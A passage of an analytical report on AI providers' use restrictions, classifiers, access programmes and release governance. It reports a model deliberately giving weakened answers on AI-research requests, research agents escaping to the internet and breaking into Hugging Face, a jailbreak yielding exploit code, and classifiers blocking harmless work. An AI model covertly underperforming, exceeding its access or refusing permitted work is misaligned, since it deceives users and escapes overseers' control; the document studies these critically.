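4. The provider can enforce it. A ban that nobody enforces restrains only those who would have behaved anyway, and it lets a company take credit for caution at no cost. In Klyman's sample, developers of open-weight models banned more uses on average (24.5) than developers of closed ones (20), perhaps because they could seldom enforce the bans. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades developers on disclosure, asks for both their enforcement methods and their enforcement statistics.
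5. It treats like cases alike. If two hospitals want the same thing and only the bigger customer gets it, the limit is probably not about danger. OpenAI grants some partners exceptions case by case, and Anthropic adjusts its limits for certain government customers. Both companies list the factors they consider, but outsiders would need to see the decisions to judge whether they are consistent.
6. Users can appeal. Automated systems scan enormous numbers of requests, so even a low error rate affects many people. OpenAI invites appeals, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, explains how to contest a restricted account. Anthropic's usage policy describes no appeal, though the company may offer one elsewhere. Users also need to know what they did wrong. Of 14 developers that Klyman discusses, eight disclosed whether users could appeal and seven whether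 they received a justification.
7. The provider revises it when the risk changes. In February 2021 OpenAI clarified that customers could not build tweet generators. Its current policy bans spam but no longer singles them out. In November 2022 it stopped making customers register their applications and relied on monitoring instead.

The criteria often conflict. A rule that allows every harmless use needs exceptions, which make it harder to follow. Anthropic's usage policy once relied on exceptions to let police forces use some office and analytical tools. The company conceded in its *Usage policy update* that these "occasionally made it difficult to understand which use cases were permitted", and rewrote the passage without changing which uses were allowed.

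Enforcing a ban on using a system for a particular purpose can conflict with privacy, because the provider has to examine what customers write and often keep it for a while. Blocking a function requires less stored data but affects everyone who needs that function. Exceptions for trusted customers reduce this problem but risk unequal treatment, because a well-known company can prove its good intentions more easily than a freelancer can.

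Revising the rules quickly is also hard on customers who have built products around the old ones. OpenAI announced its latest changes 30 days before they took effect. That is reasonable notice for a business but far too long to wait if criminals have just discovered a new method of attack.

When criteria conflict, the severity of the harm should usually take priority. A provider can defend a crude, wide block if one wrong answer might contribute to an epidemic. A wide or unclear rule is much harder to justify for spam or poor legal advice, because people can usually limit the damage afterwards.

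### Five hard cases

A security researcher tests a client's network by attacking it, so the researcher's requests to a model look like a criminal's. Anthropic allows such testing only on systems that the tester owns, that the owner has authorised them to test, or that are part of a bug bounty programme, in which a company invites outsiders to report flaws. This rule is specific, clear and narrow, but hard to enforce because the provider can't see whether the client has given permission. Anthropic therefore blocks some requests in real time, tells users that a block doesn't in itself mean they broke the rules, and lets them apply to its Cyber Verification Program for adjusted safeguards. That seems a fair compromise if approval is quick and freelancers can get it. Hugging Face's trouble with refusals during the July 2026 intrusion suggests that defenders would still have to apply before an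 emergency.

The rules are harder to defend when researchers want to test the AI system itself. Anthropic prohibits attempts to bypass its safeguards without prior authorisation, and OpenAI bans both bypassing its safeguards and unsolicited testing, so each company decides who may look for its own failures. Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter against disproportionate enforcement. A blanket exemption would go too far, because an attacker could pose as a researcher. A better one would protect people who harm nobody and promptly report what they find to the company, since an attacker has little reason to report anything.

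Consent cannot determine which pathogen research is allowed, as it can for an attack on a network whose owner agrees to it, because nobody can agree on behalf of everyone who might catch a disease. Anthropic forbids modifying, designing or testing biological agents to adjust or optimise traits such as lethality, transmissibility and resistance to treatment. Checking whether existing drugs work against a known strain probably stays within this rule. Breeding resistant strains to learn which mutations to watch for probably breaks it, even though the purpose is protective.

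Such a wide ban is easier to justify in biology than in computer security, because an outbreak can't be undone with a patch. The ban still needs a clear way for legitimate researchers to get permission. Anthropic offers a Life Sciences Verification Program with adjusted safeguards, but it is unclear from its usage policy whether approval also lifts the written ban. OpenAI has a narrower written rule against developing biological weapons, so it has to work out what a biologist intends.

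Nine of Klyman's 30 developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, banned political content in April 2024. Anthropic has since replaced its blanket ban with limits on deceptive or disruptive uses, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*, while OpenAI still prohibits both campaigning and lobbying. The argument for OpenAI's position is that persuasion on a huge scale might distort an election even if every message were true, and a rule against lying wouldn't prevent that. But the ban also stops a town council candidate from using OpenAI's models to draft an honest leaflet, which is a disadvantage against a rival who can afford to hire a writer.

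The danger in mass persuasion comes from volume and concealment, so a provider could limit those directly. Anthropic already forbids sending voters automated messages at scale that hide their artificial origin. A cap on volume would do more to address the worry about true messages, though a campaign could evade it by splitting the work among several accounts.

A user barred by country has usually done nothing wrong. Sanctions or export controls may leave the provider no choice, and it may be unable to investigate misuse in some places. But nationality and location are poor predictors of what a particular person will do, so a country limit excludes harmless users and treats similar people differently, such as two doctors on either side of a border. People willing to lie about their location can also evade it easily. Where the law allows, a provider could make exceptions for hospitals, universities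 or individuals it can identify. At a minimum, it should publish its reason for excluding a country, so that people can tell a legal obligation from a business decision.

The last case is a customer who wants to train a rival model. OpenAI's November 2026 rules forbid using its models or their outputs to help train a substitute for its products. The ban covers writing training tasks, scoring another model's answers and filtering data, and it applies even if someone else trains the model. OpenAI explains that training on its outputs "can transfer capabilities without carrying those safeguards over".

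That danger is real, but OpenAI's ban, like Meta's Llama 3 clause, also stops harmless competitors. It doesn't stop a customer from building a dangerous model that competes with nothing OpenAI sells, although other rules may. Anthropic's version covers any AI model trained on its outputs without authorisation, even a small spam filter that doesn't compete with Anthropic. A rule aimed at the danger would require the new model to have adequate safeguards, but the provider would find that hard to check. OpenAI may reasonably refuse to help its competitors, but much of its ban looks like a business term if the test is whether a provider would keep the limit without a commercial advantage.

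### Publishing a model with conditions

Once anyone can download a model, its developer cannot monitor use through logs or cut off users by closing their accounts, but it can still set conditions in a licence. A behavioural-use licence lets people copy and alter a published model, and often its code, as long as they avoid certain uses. The developer can set these conditions because it owns rights in the work, and someone who breaks them can lose permission to use it and face a lawsuit.

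In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) proposed behavioural-use licences for developers who feared misuse but still wanted to release their work. They adapted Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, by adding a list of forbidden uses and requiring anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence.

Contractor and colleagues' sample clauses show how much the wording matters. One prohibits using a weather model trained on data from the north-eastern United States to make forecasts for anywhere else. It is clear, but if it also covered modified versions, as their model licence does, somebody who had retrained the model on Californian data could not use it to forecast Californian weather. Another clause prohibits spreading "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda", and people will disagree about what that includes. They also recall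 an older software licence that required use "for Good, not Evil", and most users would believe they met that condition.

These licences became known as Responsible AI Licences. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 40,000 software and model repositories used them by the end of 2023. BLOOM, Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion all had behavioural clauses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face, of which about 12% used behavioural licences and 62% ordinary open-source ones. Some developers have since dropped such restrictions. DeepSeek, for example, restricted uses of its V3 model but published R1 under the MIT licence, which does not restrict use in this way.

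Supporters of open-source software object to limits on use on principle. The Open Source Definition, the movement's standard for licences, rules out discrimination against any person, group or field of endeavour. The related free software movement holds that people should be free to run a program for any purpose. An author who bans "surveillance" or "propaganda" imposes a personal judgement on strangers, many of whom will define those words differently.

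Use restrictions can also be hard to manage in practice, because programmers combine components from many authors. If each component came with its own list of forbidden uses, programmers would have to reconcile all the lists before using the result, and some combinations would be impossible. Version 3 of the GPL, a widely used open-source licence, prohibits adding such restrictions to software derived from GPL code.

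Defenders of behavioural licences can accept that a model released this way is not open source and should not be called that. To reduce confusion, McDuff and colleagues recommend standard clauses, with room for variation in fields such as medicine. Their online licence generator has 10 mandatory clauses and 15 optional ones. Contractor and colleagues' strongest reply is that if a developer would otherwise keep the model private, researchers gain from a licence that lets them download and study it, even with conditions. The reply fails if the developer would otherwise have published without conditions.

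Enforcement is the greater weakness. Klyman reports that lawyers are unsure whether copyright protects model weights, and that developers may be unable to sue people who received a model second-hand. A volunteer who discovers a breach by a large company may not be able to afford a lawsuit. Breaches are also difficult to discover. McDuff and colleagues explain that code-scanning software can find a model inside an application but may not reveal what the application does with it.

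Applications often drop the licence terms of the models they use. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from datasets through models to applications. When a model had a licence written for machine learning, the application kept it in only 4.2% of cases. StarCoder, a model that writes code, had 321 downstream applications with a recognised licence, and 314 of them had dropped StarCoder's terms. The study tracked labels rather than behaviour, so most of those applications may have been doing nothing forbidden. But a programmer who relied on the label would not have learned that the restrictions existed.

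Contractor and colleagues accept that licences are useful only if someone enforces them, but add that the restrictions may also deter misuse. Companies have lawyers who check software terms before anyone uses the software, and companies tend to obey restrictions to avoid being sued. Klyman agrees that businesses will probably comply. A behavioural licence is therefore most useful when the likely misuser is an established organisation, such as an insurer or a seller of surveillance equipment. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which also covers modified models, is a promising example because many users of medical AI have legal departments. Criminals will ignore a behavioural licence, so it offers almost no protection when the main danger is that people will use the model for hacking.

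### General tiers of access

Some researchers would replace each company's separate arrangements with common tiers. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three:

| Tier | Intended for | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning | Students, teachers and the public | Broad and possibly anonymous, with open weights |
| 2. Exploration | Researchers, developers and businesses | Registration, identity checks and monitoring that increase with capability; weights sometimes open |
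| 3. Frontier | Vetted organisations with a legitimate need | Hosted or otherwise controlled, with full logging; no public weights |

They would assign a system a tier from 1 to 3 on each of four scales: capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest result determines the system's tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

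A moderately capable model would enter tier 3 if it could act for long periods without supervision. Toh and Jain want independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, to apply the scales, which would treat customers of different companies more equally.

Taking the maximum is cautious but often too broad. Toh and Jain place any system offered for operational use in aviation in tier 3, so a small model that only predicts turbulence would need the same controls as a frontier model. They also propose reducing permitted access as capability, autonomy and possible consequences grow, but give no figures for how fast. The principle is sensible, but it leaves open the harder question of how much access a particular system should have.

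Formal permission is also a poor measure of who can use a system. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the processors needed to run DeepSeek V3 locally cost at least $256,000, although anyone could download the weights. A simple app can make a closed model available to far more people, including criminals with few technical skills. A regulator who sorted systems only by whether their weights are public could end up putting the strictest controls on the system that fewer people can use.

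Tiers also bundle abilities that most users need separately. A biologist approved for tier 3 would get access to a frontier model's hacking skills, and a security researcher would get access to its knowledge of pathogens. Permissions for particular functions would fit both users better, if the developer can reliably switch those functions on and off.

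## One model sold under two sets of limits

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began selling the same underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 is available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 is restricted to vetted customers and has some functions that are switched off in Fable 5. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public two months earlier. It now judged its safeguards ready for a general release, and set them to block far more than strictly necessary.

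### How Fable 5 handles a request

Fable 5 relies mainly on misuse classifiers, which are smaller AI models that check what users ask and what the main model answers. A request goes through five steps:

1. The user sends it through an app or the API.
2. The classifiers check it for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a copy of it. They also look for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model or its safeguards into allowing something they should block.
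3. If the classifiers find nothing, Fable 5 answers. It may still decline, because Anthropic also trained the model itself to refuse dangerous requests.
4. If a classifier flags the request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.
5. Anthropic keeps the request and the answer for 30 days, so that it can look for misuse spread over many requests.

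According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones such as a request to find flaws in software, and a third group that is probably harmless. Anthropic calls this third group the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin helps against jailbreaks because a trick that gets only slightly past the classifiers reaches harmless material first.

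In biology, the margin covered nearly the whole subject. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but had become less sure that this was enough. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why a narrower block was hard to build. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic parts of snake venom. A request from a weapons programme can look much like a request from these researchers. Anthropic could have held the model back until it had a more precise classifier, but estimated that this would take weeks or months.

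This much caution is easier to tolerate when flagged questions fall back to another model. Most people whose harmless question triggers a classifier still get a good answer from Opus 4.8 instead of a refusal. The people who lose most are those who needed the stronger model for the restricted subjects.

### What a vetted customer gets

Organisations that already had Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing could switch to Mythos 5 at once. For them Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity block and left the others in place. It planned a separate programme for a small number of biologists, who would get the biology and chemistry block lifted but not the cybersecurity one. The same request could therefore reach different models, depending on who sent it:

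| Request | Member of the public | Vetted cyber defender | Vetted biologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a large program to a newer version of its language | Full model | Full model | Full model |
| Find exploitable flaws in a company's software | Opus 4.8 | Full model | Opus 4.8 |
| Redesign the shell of a virus used in gene therapy | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Full model |

These separate permissions avoid bundling all access into a single top tier. The biology programme took longer to arrive. Anthropic had promised it within weeks, but by September, when it released the next version of both models, it had enrolled only the first participants. On launch day the company told Axios that it had no clear timeline for a wider cybersecurity programme (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*).

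Both versions cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. That was twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models but less than half that of Mythos Preview. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a price cut to $8 and $40 for the new versions. Vetted customers pay the same as everyone else, so Anthropic does not seem to be using the restriction to sell a premium product.

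The 30-day retention rule was harder for businesses to accept. It applied to all traffic, including requests sent through other companies' cloud services. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) noted that the rule overrode contracts in which Anthropic had agreed to store nothing, and that customers could not opt out. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, to log each time an employee viewed it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

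The rule has a safety purpose, since someone can split an attack into requests that each look innocent, and companies that copy models may use thousands of fake accounts. Even so, Anthropic soon softened it. Its September announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, let eligible customers return to zero retention until a new system was ready. Under that system, the data stays in the customer's own cloud storage, automated checks still run, and by default the customer does any human review. A bank that worries about leaks will prefer this. It looks weaker when the customer is the attacker, since that customer would be reviewing itself.

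### What a 5% trigger rate means

At launch, Anthropic expected the classifiers to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. How many of those sessions involve misuse depends on how common misuse is, and Anthropic has not published that figure. The table therefore uses three hypothetical misuse rates, along with a trigger rate of exactly 5% and the generous assumption that the classifiers catch every misuser.

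| Assumed misuse rate | Flagged, out of 100,000 sessions | Flagged and misuse | Flagged and innocent | Innocent share of flagged sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 4,900 | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 4,990 | 99.8% |

If one session in a thousand is misuse, 49 of every 50 flagged sessions belong to people who meant no harm. Any classifier that looks for something rare and triggers this often will have the same problem. If Anthropic cut the trigger rate to 2% without missing any misuse, 95% of flagged sessions would still be innocent.

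A fallback is therefore very weak evidence against a user. Closing an account because of one would be unfair, and Anthropic's milder response is more appropriate. Many of the innocent sessions also aren't classifier errors, because Anthropic deliberately reroutes ambiguous work regardless of who is doing it.

Fallbacks cluster by subject, so some users see far more of them than the average suggests. If they occurred at random, someone with 20 sessions a month would have a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95^20), but a security analyst may see them all day and a history teacher may never see one. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted routine work such as incident response and basic forensics during initial testing. That is one person's experience, but it is what one would expect from classifiers that recognise a subject more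 easily than an intention.

### Fewer false positives, and where the reduction came from

Anthropic made its first change after launch in June, when it retrained the cybersecurity classifier to close a reported gap. The new version flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

In August the company loosened the limits on biology. It retrained its biology classifier on rewritten rules, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result or explain a symptom. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional drug research.

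With Fable 5.1 in September, Claude Code users saw about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The classifier had become more precise, but Anthropic had also changed the rule to let the public use the model to find software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them. A company can always reduce false positives by allowing something it used to block. That may well be the right decision, but the resulting drop doesn't show how well the classifier tells attackers from defenders.

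Comparing the two versions on the same test shows roughly how much the safeguards still reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Because they are the same model, rerouted tasks probably explain most of the gap. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, so the reduction depends greatly on the kind of work.

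Fable 5 also launched with a limit that users could not see. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about developing cutting-edge AI. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page safety document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers accused the company of secret sabotage. Jeremy Howard, who had written about GPT-2's release in 2019, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was obstructing elsewhere. Within about a day of the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limit visible.

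Hiding a limit makes it harder to evade, because evaders can't tell which requests fail. But honest users can't tell either, so anyone who gets a poor answer about training a model has to wonder whether the question was hard or the answer was sabotaged. That doubt damages trust well beyond the 0.03% of traffic affected.

### OpenAI's access programme

OpenAI had started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals could go through an automated identity check and companies could apply for their teams. By May it had three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes:

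| Level | Intended users | Security work it allows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | General help, but no working attack code for a known flaw |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking patches, reproducing a known flaw in a test environment |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A limited group protecting critical infrastructure | Authorised attacks on live systems to test their defences |

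OpenAI still blocked approved defenders from using the model to steal credentials, deploy malware or attack other people's systems. It also required members to protect their accounts against phishing, which is sensible because attackers have a reason to steal approved accounts.

The two companies loosened their limits in different ways. Anthropic leaves the model unchanged and removes a classifier's block. OpenAI relaxed its classifiers for the middle level and trained a separate version of the model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to refuse less for the top level. GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the main difference for its users was that it refused fewer requests.

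In OpenAI's published example, a user asks for a test attack on a live address without providing proof that the owner agreed. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines, while GPT-5.5-Cyber goes ahead. For GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI relies on vetting customers beforehand, monitoring, and limits on approved uses. For a later model, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes training that keeps the model within the scope a researcher sets. This training should help prevent accidents, but a researcher who lies about the scope would get around it.

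The programmes also differed in size. Neowin reported that OpenAI was opening its cyber model to thousands of developers, while Anthropic had chosen a small group. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argued in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* that an ability shared by only 200 organisations hardly helps the industry. But each new member adds an account that someone could steal or misuse.

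By November the two approaches had moved closer together. Anthropic was inviting security teams to apply for Mythos 5.2, while OpenAI at first offered GPT-6 Cyber to only a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026) lists the model at $20 and $100 per million tokens, well above the price of the general GPT-6 models. Small hospitals and volunteer maintainers may therefore pass the vetting but be unable to afford much use.

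### Jailbreaks and unauthorised users

In tests before launch, Anthropic's classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks when nobody tried to evade them. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and did not find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short initial test. These are good results, but a thousand curious users would put in as many hours on the first morning after launch.

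Within three days of the launch, the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government's response took both models off the market until the end of June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

Anthropic argued that the gap was minor. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale to rate jailbreaks on four things: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how easy they are to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first. Anthropic was judging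 its own product by a scale it had proposed, but other researchers can repeat the comparison because most of the models are public. Anthropic later let Fable 5.1 look for flaws, which is consistent with its view that this part of the behaviour was not very dangerous.

The failure with Mythos Preview in April was different. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group got into the model through a contractor's environment on the day Anthropic announced it. About two weeks later, Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had used the model ever since, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

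Mythos Preview was protected mainly by restricting who could use it, and careful vetting of 50 partners did not address a weak point at one of Anthropic's own suppliers. The lack of reported harm seems due more to the group's intentions than to any safeguard. Hosting did limit the damage in that Anthropic could still end the group's access, since nothing in the reports suggests that the group obtained the weights.

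### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. He wrote that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He also announced a separate delay in training the company's next model. Fable 5.2, released three weeks earlier, stayed on sale.

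Amodei described a standard for classifiers that rises with the model's capability. An error rate that is tolerable when a missed request yields a mediocre exploit may be too high when it yields an excellent one. He did not say that the classifiers on existing models had failed. Anthropic published no figures for the standard or for how far its classifiers fell short, so outsiders cannot tell when the pause should end.

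A company loses sales when it postpones a launch, which makes the safety explanation more believable. The evidence is somewhat ambiguous, though, because Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the essay appeared. Investors may have been reacting to something else in the essay.

Sending a dangerous request to a weaker fallback model is safe only while that model is too weak to help an attacker much, and the cheaper models keep improving. On one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 67.6% in November, above the 61.7% of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted customers in September. The company can keep an older model as the fallback, as it did when it kept sending Fable 5.1's flagged cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8 after Opus 5 came out. But customers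 will find the fallback increasingly frustrating as the gap between it and newer models widens, and the newer cheap models will need strong classifiers of their own.

Hosted limits are most useful for making misuse slow, expensive and visible while the provider keeps correcting its mistakes. Anthropic, for example, changed its classifiers at least three times in four months. Even with these limits, the provider can't tell what a user intends, and blocking an ability works only as long as people can't get it elsewhere. Once Kimi K3.1 Pro, a downloadable Chinese model, had matched Mythos 5 at hacking, blocking hacking in Fable 5 made little difference to attackers who could run Kimi.

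## Decisions by developers and their customers

Besides governments, both the developer of an AI system and the organisation that uses it have a claim to decide what the system refuses, when to loosen its limits and whom to exempt from them. For Fable 5, Anthropic alone made these decisions, though customers could object.

### Who approves a release

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group drawn from the company's leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. Top management can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

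Capability thresholds determine how strict the safeguards have to be. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it must also reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans a release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to be rated Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

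OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, forbids deployment if the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. OpenAI has sometimes cautiously treated a model as over a threshold because tests could not rule it out. But the framework gives no figure for acceptable risk, and whether a model has crossed a threshold is ultimately a "holistic judgment". The framework allows OpenAI to consult outside experts but does not require it.

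| Who | Part in the decision | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends safeguards | Only if management agrees |
| Management | Approves or rejects the recommendation | Yes |
| Board committee | Oversees the decision | Yes, on behalf of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI |
| Outside experts | Test the model or give an opinion | No |

The board committee's power matters most because its members don't run the business. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, explains that commitments to state attorneys general kept safety decisions under the nonprofit's control. The group sees early signs that the nonprofit is not using that control as intended and may lack the staff and access to do so, though it acknowledges that much of the relevant information is private.

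OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a review at two points: before employees start using a model in their ordinary work, and before the public gets it. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, sets out the steps:

1. During research, the model stays in an isolated environment without internet access, and OpenAI monitors everything it does.
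2. Before staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round security restrictions and whether monitors can detect misbehaviour. It also replays recorded work from Codex, its programming assistant, to see how the new model behaves. The company adds the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse that the public version will have.
3. Before release, it runs more safety tests, attacks the safeguards with automated tools and goes through the alerts from the period of staff use. Outsiders test the most capable models.

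The review before staff use adds to the older practice of checking a model just before launch. A model in staff use can reach the internet, the company's internal messages, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, so it can do damage before any customer has seen it. Staff use reveals less about misuse, since few employees try to use the model to build a weapon or steal from a bank. The Safety Advisory Group "may" examine the decision at each stage, but again nothing seems to require it to.

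According to Wang's *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a similar structure, with capability thresholds, risk reports, executive approval and sometimes outside review. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that companies' policies commonly set conditions for halting development and plan for internal and external oversight, though the details differ.

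Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a stricter test of such arrangements. A company should name the person who owns each decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, publish a number that others can measure, and show that somebody has used or tested the power to stop. OpenAI does fairly well on the power to stop. It halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research agent reached the internet. It does worse on naming who owns each decision. Its frameworks assign decisions to groups and job titles, so outsiders may never learn who approved a release that goes badly wrong.

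### What developers know and how fast they can act

The developer has run the tests, seen unreleased versions and watched the model fail. Some dangers show up only in those tests, and a customer who first uses the model on launch day cannot check for them. But developers know only part of what their systems will do when other people use them. Goemans and colleagues argue that even good testing before release cannot anticipate every harness and use. OpenAI treats its capability tests as a lower bound on what its models can do.

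A developer that hosts its system can also spot misuse that no single customer would notice. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for suspicious activity across many accounts, including cyberattacks, biological misuse and attempts to copy its models. But a developer may not understand the data it has. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from the company's own agents in May 2026, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, after the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

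A developer that hosts its model can also intervene quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room*, which covers internal research rather than customers' use, describes a central switch that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. People take longer to respond. When the research agent reached the internet on 20 September, monitoring detected it within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job.

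All of this supports giving developers the power to refuse or withdraw a dangerous system. It is a much weaker argument for letting them settle questions that don't depend on technical knowledge, such as whether a council candidate should be allowed to draft a leaflet with OpenAI's models.

### Objections to developer authority

The people who approve a release also need the revenue from it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many lasting years. A company with such bills can still pause new releases out of caution, as Anthropic did in November, but each month of delay costs it more money.

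Developers' power is also concentrated. Wang cites Stanford University's finding that industry produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, while the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40. Competition among many equally good suppliers would correct arbitrary limits, because customers could switch, but it would also undermine necessary ones, because attackers could switch too.

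Developers have no public mandate. Their rules on politics, policing and research affect people who never signed a contract with them, and voters cannot remove the executives who wrote the rules. A customer who wants to challenge a decision usually has to appeal to the company that made it.

### Outside evaluators and binding rules

Developers can answer some of these objections by letting others check their work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations whose staff would examine the company's safety work from inside. The arrangement includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported complaints that the evaluators' access was too narrow. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist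 yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

Better access would not give the evaluators a veto. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. A published warning can still have an effect. According to NPR, a recent report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own development led to calls for new regulation. But a warning has to persuade somebody with power, and there may not be time for that before a release.

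A developer could go further and sign a contract that lets an outside body block a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues see this as a step between voluntary disclosure and law. Such a contract would deal with the conflict of interest, as long as the body did not depend on the developer for income. It would not solve the problem of the mandate, because outside bodies such as METR are not elected either.

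Binding internal rules are the other response. A company that writes down in advance what would make it stop will find it harder to rationalize a launch. OpenAI's governance framework is also the one California requires it to publish, so departing from it carries legal risk. But OpenAI can rewrite the framework. Its legal department oversees changes, the boards that supervise the framework see the important ones, and the company publishes its reasons within 30 days of the update. OpenAI can therefore weaken its commitments fairly easily if it does so openly, though it would be difficult to do so quietly.

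Rules of this kind also depend on employees who are willing to object. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which any worker can pull to stop the factory without punishment. OpenAI lets any employee nominate a safety incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements between colleagues. This right lets employees raise concerns but not halt work.

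### The customer's claim

Wang argues that developers should decide whether to release a dangerous capability, but that the organisation using a system should have the final say on what it does within that organisation. A developer may know that its model is good at transferring files, but not whether a law firm has approved the recipient, whether the account is personal or whether the client has consented.

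Wang compares the two claims on six criteria and scores each side:

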